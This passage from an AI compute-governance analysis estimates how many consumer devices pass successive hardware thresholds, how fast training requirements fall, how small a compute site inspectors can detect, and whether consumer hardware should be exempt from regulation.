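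Step 1 has no row because it applies to sets of devices. The earlier estimates were about 6,000 sets of fast gaming cards and 10,000 American workplaces with enough Macs, and both rest on assumed shares.

Even at Step 3 under the both-rule, the devices are located at about 2 million addresses, roughly 70 to 200 times the number of data centres above 0.1 MW.

### Where the count jumps

From Step 2 down, neighbouring Steps differ in computing rate by a factor of 3 or 3.3. The next table shows the factor by which the central count grows from one Step to the next, the class that adds the most devices, and that class's share of the increase.

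| Change | Both-rule: factor | Class adding most | Either-rule: factor | Class adding most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 to 3 | from zero | Gaming cards (88%) | 21 | Macs (65%) |
| Step 3 to 4 | 8.6 | Gaming cards (88%) | 11 | Consoles (31%) |
| Step 4 to 5 | 7.5 | Gaming cards (63%) | 7.5 | Phones (86%) |
| Step 5 to 6 | 6.4 | Phones (84%) | 1.01 | Gaming cards (78%) |

Under the both-rule, the count grows most between Steps 5 and 6, by 1.15 billion devices. Of these, 970 million are phones that pass because of their neural processors. Without phones, the count would only double, from 184 million to 364 million, and most of that increase would be locked consoles. Excluding phones and consoles that owners cannot use for fine-tuning, the total at Step 6 is about 330 million.

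Under the either-rule, phones enter the count one Step earlier, when the memory threshold drops from 16 to 8 GB. Moving from Step 5 to Step 6 then adds very few devices, because the memory threshold stays at 8 GB and nearly every device that reaches 10 TFLOP/s has at least that much. The largest increase, a factor of 21, comes from Macs with at least 24 GB of memory, which pass Step 3 regardless of speed.

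### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others at their central values. The tests are:

- **32-bit accumulation:** halve the rates of Nvidia's gaming cards, as is usual for training.
- **Phones or consoles out:** drop the whole class. Handheld gaming PCs go with the consoles.
- **Low memory shares:** use the low estimates of how many phones, Macs and workstations qualify. For phones at Step 6, that share also depends on the neural processor.
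- **Steam only:** assume that no gaming cards exist outside the 175 million computers that run Steam.
- **Shorter lives:** cut every average lifespan by a quarter, to 4.5 years for graphics cards and computers, 6 for consoles and 3 for phones.

| Test | Both-rule, Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Either-rule, Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit accumulation | −88% | at least −20% | at least −9% | −2% at most | at least −4% |
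| Phones out | 0 | 0 | −14% | −73% | −27% |
| Low memory shares | −6% | −6% | −3% | −30% | −21% |
| Steam only | −30% | −29% | −22% | −4% | −5% |
| Consoles out | 0 | 0 | −2% | −10% | −28% |
| Shorter lives | −7% | −6% | −13% | −10% | −8% |

The rows run from the largest effect at any Step to the smallest. The accumulation convention comes first because it removes every gaming card from Step 3, leaving only about 0.4 million workstations. It also removes the RTX 5070 Ti and the RTX 3090 at Step 4, and the RTX 3060 and the laptop version of the RTX 4060 at Step 5. Some less common models would drop out too, so those entries are minimums. At Step 6 the convention could affect only the Switch 2.

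Phones affect the count most, changing it by a billion devices at Step 6. Memory shares change it by about 400 million, lifespans and consoles by about 135 million each, and the accumulation convention by only tens of millions.

Lifespans had the weakest evidence of any input, but they have the smallest maximum percentage effect on the count because most devices that pass a threshold are too new to have failed. A better study of how long graphics cards last would therefore improve the total less than a better estimate of the number of cards outside Steam. At Steps 3 to 5, the number of those cards matters more than any other input except the accumulation convention. Uncertainty about their number could raise the total by more than it could lower it. If the shipment figures are right, the Step 4 total rises by 53%.

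The choice of rule at Step 4 affects the count more than any of these assumptions does. Switching from the both-rule to the either-rule multiplies the count by 13.

### Combining the ranges

A lower bound that uses the low value of every input is too low, because all the inputs would have to be low at once. Suppose a count is the product of five independent inputs with similar percentage errors, and each has a 10% chance of falling below its low value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true count falls below the product of the five low values about once in 500 cases, while readers would probably assume a chance closer to one in ten.

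A simple way to correct the range of a sum is to square the distance between each class's low value and its central value, add the squares and take the square root, then do the same for the high values. At Step 5 under the both-rule, the low values are below the central ones by 71 million for gaming cards, 18 million for computers and workstations, 2 million for consoles and 30 million for phones. These distances add up to 121 million, but the correction reduces the total to 79 million. For the high values, it reduces the total from 186 million to 114 million. The range narrows from 93–400 million to 135–328 million.

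The range barely narrows where one device class dominates. At Step 4, the corrected range is 15 to 44 million instead of 14 to 47 million, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from gaming cards.

For a product, the method uses logarithms. The central device count at Step 4 is 2.07 times the low count, and the central ratio of sites to devices, 0.60, is 1.88 times the low ratio, 0.32. Multiplying the two low values gives 4.4 million sites. The natural logarithms of 2.07 and 1.88 are 0.73 and 0.63, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.96, which corresponds to a factor of 2.6. The method therefore raises the lower bound from 4.4 to 6.5 million sites and reduces the upper bound from 41 to 32 million.

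The method assumes that errors are independent, but some are not. The same lifespan assumption affects graphics cards, Macs and workstations, and an error in Steam's mix of models shifts several Steps at once. The true ranges probably lie between the corrected ones and the simple ones.

### A fixed threshold

If the threshold stays the same, the count rises as owners replace old devices. If makers ship another 43 million gaming cards between June 2026 and June 2027, about as many as in the year before and with the same mix of models, the shipment-based count of desktop cards, after subtracting those that fail, grows by 21% at Step 3, 37% at Step 4, 14% at Step 5 and 12% at Step 6. The count grows fastest at Step 4 because 37% of new cards pass that step, compared with only about 19% of working cards. At Step 6, almost all new cards pass, but so did many of the old cards they replace.

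This growth does not depend on products getting faster. If sales held at 43 million cards a year and cards lasted 6 years on average, the fleet would settle at about 258 million cards, with 95 million above Step 4 instead of 40 million. About 40% of the phones sold in the first half of 2026 pass Step 6, compared with 21% of those in use, so the number of phones above that step would rise from a billion to about 1.9 billion by the time the current phones had been replaced. The memory shortage could delay this growth by lowering the share of new phones and laptops with enough memory.

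Fixed thresholds on training compute also capture more over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They counted about 30 in April 2025 and expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with more new ones each year than the year before. When they defined the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, the forecast stayed steady at 14 to 16 models a year. A hardware threshold tied to the fastest device on sale would probably also keep the count steadier, but it would rise over time and leave ever faster devices below it.

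### A fixed capability

If the aim is to cover every device that can train a model of a given capability, the threshold itself has to fall. Suppose the computation needed for that capability shrinks by the same factor each year. After a number of years, the requirement equals today's requirement divided by that factor raised to the number of years. A single device can complete the run once the requirement has dropped to what the device can deliver. Taking logarithms gives

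**years = ln(FLOP needed today ÷ FLOP one device delivers) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency factor)**

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training at 10^24 FLOP. A device with the rate in Step 3, running for 100 days at 40% utilization, delivers 300 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP. A 10^24 FLOP run needs 964 times as much. If efficiency triples every year, closing that gap takes ln(964) ÷ ln(3) = 6.87 ÷ 1.10 = 6.3 years.

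The table repeats the calculation for a single device at each Step.

| Step | Years at 3× a year | 6× | 16× | 60× | Devices under the both-rule, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 million |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 28 million |
| 5 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 214 million |
| 6 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 billion |

If the requirement falls threefold each year, it drops by about one Step a year, and each Step multiplies the number of capable devices by six to nine. Replacing old cards adds at most 37% a year. The count grows from the first few million devices to the first billion in 3.1 years at the slowest rate of decline and in 10 months at the fastest.

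The yearly factor matters far more than the other inputs. Letting the device run for 200 days instead of 100 shortens the wait by nearly eight months if the yearly factor is 3, and by two months if it is 60. Faster hardware also shortens the wait, but only slightly. The RTX 5090 came out a little over two years after the RTX 4090, and its peak rate is 27% higher, a gain of about 11% a year.

The efficiency gains also reduce what a limit on training runs can prevent. When MIRI explained its choice of thresholds, it imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years later. If efficiency improved 16-fold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after two years produce a model that takes 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP today.

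### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not include memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 24 GB in Step 3 can hold a model with 1.5 billion parameters during full training, with no room for activations. Under the common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP suits a model with 2.9 billion parameters, which needs 47 GB. The owner would have to train a smaller model for longer or move parts of the larger one in and out of slower memory, so the wait is longer than the table shows. A 512 GB Mac Studio has ample memory but less than a tenth of the computing rate.

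The formula also assumes that every owner has access to the efficiency gains. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. One source of such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the computation that went into the larger model. Someone training at home would need access to that model or to a data set made with it.

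Matching an old model is very different from building a new best one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, more training computation explained 80% to 90% of performance, and the computation behind the top model grew almost 5,000 times. The computation that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score on a broad knowledge test fell by a factor of 50. The table of waiting times therefore shows how long it takes to catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, not when a gaming card could train a model better than any in existence.

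Efficiency may also improve more slowly for small training runs than for large ones. According to Epoch AI's summary of experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the modern type of language model needed 6.3 times less computation than an older type at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern holds at larger sizes, some of the measured progress benefits only large runs, and the formula overstates what a single device can do. However, extrapolating to 10^21 FLOP is risky because the experiments were tiny by comparison. A strict treaty would also impose a long-term limit on computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that capabilities could stagnate if computation stopped growing, but that developers facing a long-term limit might find algorithms that make better use of small runs.

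### How fast the requirement falls

The factor of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. The paper estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from general text, and excludes later training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem before answering.

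Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the algorithms and data stay the same while the computation varies, which shows how much computation alone contributes. The remaining improvement among the best models implies that algorithms improve by a factor of 6 a year. This estimate depends heavily on a dozen Llama models. One family implies a factor of 4 and another 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers also assumed that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

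The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the smallest training runs that reached that level between 2023 and 2025. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen support rates of this size. The newer one came out 7.5 months after the older, used about a tenth of the training computation and did better on tests, which amounts to a reduction of roughly 40 times a year.

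The individual lines vary too much for the average to be reliable. One falls by a factor of 2 a year and another by almost 30,000. Newer models also tend to do more computation when answering, which raises their scores but doesn't count as training. Developers also increasingly train for the kinds of test in the index. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic attributed the high result to two unusually inefficient models. Leaving them out lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim.

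The author and the critic then predicted how much training computation the most efficient model would need, by 29 September 2026, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The author predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. Comparing the predictions with models released since would be a better test than fitting another trend line to the same data.

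The table applies each rate to the Step 3 example.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Stated range | Years until one Step 3 device suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 | 1.8–5.3 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | none | 2.5 |
| MIRI, author's overall view | 20 | 2–200 | 2.3 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | none | 1.7 |

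A factor between 6 and 20 seems most reasonable for catching up with an existing model. The lowest estimate omits later training, and the highest depends on a few extreme lines. The falling price of running a model gives some support to lower rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of how fast the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the gain for openly available models was a factor of about 3 per year.

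With Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50, the wait in the example is anywhere from 1.8 to 9.9 years, which is too uncertain for planning around a date. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that if the wait ended with one consumer graphics card able to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computing hardware would probably become infeasible, and the algorithmic progress that led there would be almost impossible to reverse.

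### What one card can already run

Owners of gaming cards can download models that others have trained, so they do not have to wait for training to become that cheap. Epoch AI compared the best openly available models that fit on one RTX 5090 with the best models of any kind. On four measures of performance, the models that fit on the card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on one index, where OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024.

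Small models are more likely than large ones to be tuned for particular tests, so Epoch AI thinks the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The comparison ends in August 2025, and nothing newer appears to measure the same lag.

Much weaker devices may be able to run models that are not far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's data include an 8-billion-parameter model from May 2025 that scored 61% on a set of graduate-level science questions, about eight months after the frontier reached 60%. In 4-bit form, a model of that size fits on a graphics card at Step 5 or 6. A single test is weak evidence, particularly for small models.

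More recent figures cover open models of every size. Epoch AI reports that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag was 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These figures don't apply to models that run on a single consumer card, because the best open models are now too large for one. Barnett puts their size at around 1 TB, which would fill the memory of 32 RTX 5090s or two of the largest Mac Studios.

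If developers keep releasing their models, a new capability can reach roughly a million RTX 5090 owners within about a year. Those owners can also use QLoRA to fine-tune the models they download, but training a model with that capability from scratch on the same card would remain out of reach for longer.

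## What a regulator can reach at each threshold

The consumer devices above Step 6 have a combined peak rate of about 38 million H100-equivalents, more than the 31 million of all the world's data-centre AI chips. But most of these consumer devices are poorly suited to training. If we count only the consumer computing power that owners could use for training, a rule limited to data centres would cover about three quarters of the total. Extending the rule to each lower Step would add some computing power and a great many owners.

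### Shares of computing power

Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as a number of chips, is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of the world total. The number of physical chips was much smaller. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company, the largest seller, had shipped 7 million chips of its two main generations outside China by October 2025.

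The 15.7 million traced to an owning company make up 78% of the computing power, not 78% of the chips. Chinese companies hold about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million. The other 3.4 million fall under "Other", a label that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses for every buyer outside the largest companies and China.

These totals describe the end of 2025 and need updating to 30 June 2026. Epoch AI estimated that there were about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying the mid-2025 estimate by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

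A second calculation gives the same answer. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, so the next two quarters would have added 5 million and 6.3 million. Some of these chips were still awaiting installation in June. Assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and installation, about 25 million H100-equivalents were running by then.

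Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit arithmetic, while the device count uses 16-bit. The difference rarely matters, because most chips run twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards, so the two totals hardly overlap.

The next table multiplies the number of consumer devices that each Step adds under the both-rule by a typical compute rate for that group. The rates come from the specifications of common models, weighted by the number of each model. Phones count at 17 TFLOP/s, a figure converted from a neural-processor rating.

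The training columns leave out locked consoles, halve the rate for gaming cards, and keep only the roughly 100 million phones on which owners could fine-tune a model of several billion parameters. Those phones count at 5 TFLOP/s, half their graphics processors' peak, because heat and software held the tested phone to 15% of its peak, compared with the 30% assumed for larger machines.

| Rule extends down to | Devices added (million) | Typical rate (TFLOP/s) | Rated compute added (million H100-equivalents) | Share of rated compute covered | Training compute added (million H100-equivalents) | Share of training compute covered |
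|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | – | – | 31 | 45% | 31 | 74% |
| Step 3 | 3.3 | 370 | 1.2 | 47% | 0.7 | 76% |
| Step 4 | 25 | 180 | 4.6 | 53% | 2.5 | 82% |
| Step 5 | 186 | 64 | 12 | 71% | 6.3 | 97% |
| Step 6 | 1,150 | 17 | 20 | 100% | 1.3 | 100% |

The first row assumes that the rule covers every data-centre AI chip, including older ones below Step 2, such as the A100. The 100% in the last row excludes all weaker devices, such as the 3.7 billion phones below Step 6, which would add about 7 million H100-equivalents at an assumed 2 TFLOP/s each. The consumer share of rated compute ranges from 40% with the low device counts to 65% with the high counts.

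Even the training columns overstate consumer devices' share, because data-centre chips run around the clock and home devices don't. If home devices were available for 8 hours a day, they would supply about 10% of the world's training compute instead of 26%. Adding up rates also assumes that the devices could work together as one computer, but ordinary home connections are far too slow for that.

The gap is wider still for running models. Li's measure of capacity for AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, rose 4.6-fold in a year when the peak rate rose 2.6-fold. On that measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of eight H200s, which are H100s with more memory. The measure is a theoretical estimate, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed in a test with one large model.

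The consumer share of rated compute is also shrinking. It would fall from 55% to 37% by mid-2027 if data-centre compute grew 2.6-fold again and consumer compute grew by a quarter. This decline matters for a rule meant to keep anyone from overtaking the leading developers, but much less for a rule about a fixed capability, since a gaming card can do the same work however many data centres exist.

### How small a site inspectors can find

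A rule on hardware works only if inspectors can find the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect finding undeclared chips to fail first as limits get lower. Sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, but smaller sites are much harder to find.

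The reason is mostly cooling. A site of that size draws about 10 MW and turns it all into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of the rest do. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out on a satellite image.

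| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged units outside a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Electricity records likewise become less useful for smaller sites. A data centre has a high, flat load day and night, which is unusual at 10 MW, but at 0.1 MW it is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but only of the outside of the building, and the country concerned can close its airspace to them. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might report them.

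Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. In it, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the only four below that size, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. This is good evidence that large sites can be found, but it doesn't reliably establish the smallest detectable size, especially since intelligence agencies may have better methods. Deliberate hiding could raise that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

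Several proposed limits are below this range. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would license computing clusters above 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s and ban them above 10^19 and 10^20. In 16-bit arithmetic, licensing would start at about 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the bans would start at about 10,000 and 100,000. A satellite could therefore help enforce the bans but not the licences. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 chips, which is 1/625 of the detectable size.

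A regulator can detect consumer hardware from outside only when someone has gathered a very large number of devices in one place. About 30,000 RTX 4090s have the rated compute of 10,000 H100s, and at up to 450 W each they need at least as much cooling. A warehouse full of them would look like any other data centre. The 48 cards that reach Step 1 draw about 22 kW, and one card in a bedroom has no detectable signature. Below warehouse scale, a regulator would have to rely on sales records, informants and owners' declarations.

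### The case for exempting consumer hardware

Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from hardware rules, partly to protect privacy. Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the fullest argument for an exemption in *Part III*, a study of chips with a built-in security processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, or block forbidden uses. They propose first counting existing data-centre chips from makers' records, then recalling some of them to add the processor. They consider a recall of consumer graphics cards impractical. Without one, restricting new sales would achieve little, because anyone with bad intentions could use an old card.

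Aarne and Petrie add that few actors could exploit the exemption on a large scale. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice a government or large company that used consumer cards in bulk, and a buyer who needed a large fraction of all cards would be even more conspicuous. Individuals could still fine-tune and run models, but Aarne and Petrie expect them to lack access to the most powerful ones. The exemption would require reasonable efforts to make consumer chips less useful for large-scale computing, as well as measures to stop any one actor from stockpiling them.

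The counts support the point about recalls, because finding the cards would be harder than paying for them. About 2.9 million gaming cards pass Step 3, spread across nearly 2 million addresses with no register. Buying them all back at an assumed $3,000 each would cost $8.7 billion, less than 1% of the nearly $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI expects the world to be investing in AI chips and data centres in 2026. If nine in ten owners accepted, 290,000 cards would remain, with a combined rating of about 106,000 H100-equivalents. At Step 5, the same acceptance rate would leave 14 million cards.

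The claim about stockpiling depends on the size of the stockpile. To collect 100,000 H100-equivalents, a buyer would need about 270,000 cards of the Step 3 class, almost a tenth of all that exist, which would be hard to hide. A set of 48 cards would be easier to hide because it is only one in 60,000 of the cards in that class.

The expectation that individuals will lack powerful models has the least support. It holds if developers keep their models' parameters secret, but many now publish them. Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one gaming card were only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

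Scher and colleagues also exclude nearly all private owners with their 16-chip limit. They argue that verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. That reasoning applies to the largest training runs but has little bearing on fine-tuning.

Another comparison supports the exemption. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million data-centre chips have no traceable owner, probably again counting in H100-equivalents. All consumer devices above Step 3 are together rated at 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A government that could not account for a million H100-equivalents in data centres would gain little by registering a similar amount of computing power spread over 2 million homes and offices.

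### Objections to the exemption

Fine-tuning needs so little computation that a rule exempting consumer devices hardly affects it. Even a device at Step 6 can finish the earlier example, with an 8-billion-parameter model, in about two days. About 330 million devices pass Step 6 and give their owners enough control to fine-tune a model. A rule that went down to Step 3 would cover 1% of these devices, and one that went down to Step 4 would cover 9%. Going down to Step 5 would cover 55%, but the regulator would then have to deal with well over 100 million owners. The objection is correct about what the exemption leaves out, but it does not show that a somewhat lower threshold would help, because nearly all these devices are below Step 4.

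The exemption also weakens with time, because the same capability takes less computation each year. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. A set of chips just below the 16-chip limit would need 20 years to do that much computation at 40% utilization. If the requirement fell sixfold a year for two years, the same set could train an equally capable model in less than seven months, using 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft treaty requires approval for a run of that size, but the site would be far too small to find from outside. The same run would take about 13 months on 47 RTX 4090s at their usual training rate.

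Aarne and Petrie reply that progress in algorithms also helps the owners of large data centres. Those owners' models should stay ahead of anything trained on a few cards, and the owners can use the lead to build defences. On this view, rules need to cover only the most advanced models at any given time. The reply works for dangers that a better-equipped defender can counter, such as attacks on software that somebody can repair in time, but less well where attack takes far fewer resources than defence. Aarne and Petrie do not rule out that even small amounts of computing power could pose a serious threat. In that case, they say, the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies helped by AI, because the cards would already be in people's homes.

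The third objection is that many small machines can in principle be pooled, so a limit on each device does not limit what a group can do. One per cent of the gaming cards above Step 4 is 250,000 cards, which provide about 26,000 H100-equivalents at their usual training rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Aarne and Petrie think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a model that is very powerful for its time across a large number of home computers. A project that needed 250,000 willing owners would also be hard to keep secret. Pooling is a greater concern for older capabilities, which need fewer participants each year.

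### Export controls on computers in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers to many countries, with limits set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As computers got faster and cheaper, a limit that had once covered only supercomputers came to cover ordinary business machines.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, looked for the performance level below which control was no longer practical. It considered how large and expensive a machine was, how many were already installed, and how much its owner depended on the maker for installation and upkeep. That level was the lower bound for any workable limit, and the upper bound was the performance needed for the military uses of concern. A limit made sense only if the upper bound was above the lower one.

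They concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that this level would rise to 7,000 by 1997. The Clinton administration revised its limits in January 1996. Exporters to a group of countries that included China and Russia now needed a licence only above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military buyers.

In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the Stanford study lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion that these computers were uncontrollable, and that the study had not assessed what the countries of concern could do with them. The auditors objected that the government had relaxed a rule based on a judgement about numbers that nobody had properly documented, but they did not show that the computers were controllable.

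The limit for civilian buyers kept rising and reached 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, 27 times the 1996 figure. By then the auditors had moved closer to the study's view. Their December 2000 report called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link several uncontrolled computers, and called MTOPS an outdated measure. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006.

The same test applies to AI hardware. The fastest device in the count is the RTX PRO 6000, at 500 TFLOP/s, with an assumed 200,000 in use. The lowest workable limit on a single device is therefore probably a little above 500 TFLOP/s. That minimum rises slowly, since peak rates of the best gaming cards improved by only about 11% a year over the last generation.

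In the 1990s, the upper bound was fairly stable. A given military calculation needed roughly the same computing power from year to year, so most of the pressure came from faster products. In AI, the computing power needed for an existing capability falls by a factor of perhaps 6 to 20 a year, so the gap closes mainly because the upper bound drops. Raising the limit, as the US government did repeatedly, would restore a list of controllable machines but would not keep the capability out of reach.

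### Rules that need fewer contacts

A regulator can cover much of the world's computing power without dealing with millions of owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of data-centre AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If that share held until June 2026, the five companies owned about 22 million H100-equivalents at that point.

| Rule covers | Parties to deal with | Share of rated compute | Share of training compute |
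|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest owners | 5 | 32% | 53% |
| All data-centre AI chips | Owners of perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 sites, plus many small ones | 45% | 74% |
| Data centres and devices down to Step 3 | 2.1 million more owners | 47% | 76% |
| Data centres and devices down to Step 4 | 18 million more owners | 53% | 82% |

A rule for large holdings covers the most compute for each holder the regulator has to contact. Extending it to sets of gaming cards above the rate in Step 1 would add about 96,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of the data-centre total, if the estimate of about 6,000 such sets is right. The gain is small, but these are the consumer devices closest to a small data centre. The rule should use a computing rate, because a memory limit alone would also cover thousands of offices full of laptops.

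Records of who owns large holdings do not identify who uses the chips. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a regulator would need cloud companies to disclose their customers. Ownership records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in 2024. That many chips would fill several sites large enough for satellites to find, or thousands of sites too small for them to detect.

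Registering only new sales would spare the regulator from searching for old devices, but coverage would grow slowly. Makers ship about 43 million gaming cards a year, of which 16 million pass Step 4. By the shipment-based count, which is higher than the central one, working desktop cards above that Step would rise from 40 to 55 million in a year, and the register would then contain roughly 29% of them. If cards last 6 years on average, half of those in use today would still work four and a half years from now. The register would also need updating at every resale. Only about 1.2 million cards a year pass Step 3, and sellers there could record large orders instead of every buyer. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar scheme, in which distributors would have to prove, for a random sample of cards, that they had sold them to ordinary consumers.

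Duties on makers involve the fewest parties. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design nearly all graphics cards, and perhaps a dozen companies cover the other classes. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track new AI chips at almost any threshold because so few companies make the chips and their memory. TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, while three other companies make all the high-bandwidth memory. Gaming cards use neither that packaging nor that memory, so a regulator would have to track the processors themselves and separate them from the many other products of the same factories.

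Makers could also change what their products can do. Aarne and Petrie mention a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or that have very fast connections to other chips, to encourage makers to sell more limited devices modeled on game consoles. Such limits suit devices that depend on their maker's system software and online services, as consoles and phones do. Owners of graphics cards have more control over the software they run. In 2021 Nvidia sold the RTX 3060 with a restriction that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, to keep miners from buying up the supply. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction, and by May 2022 miners had software that bypassed it on most of the restricted cards.
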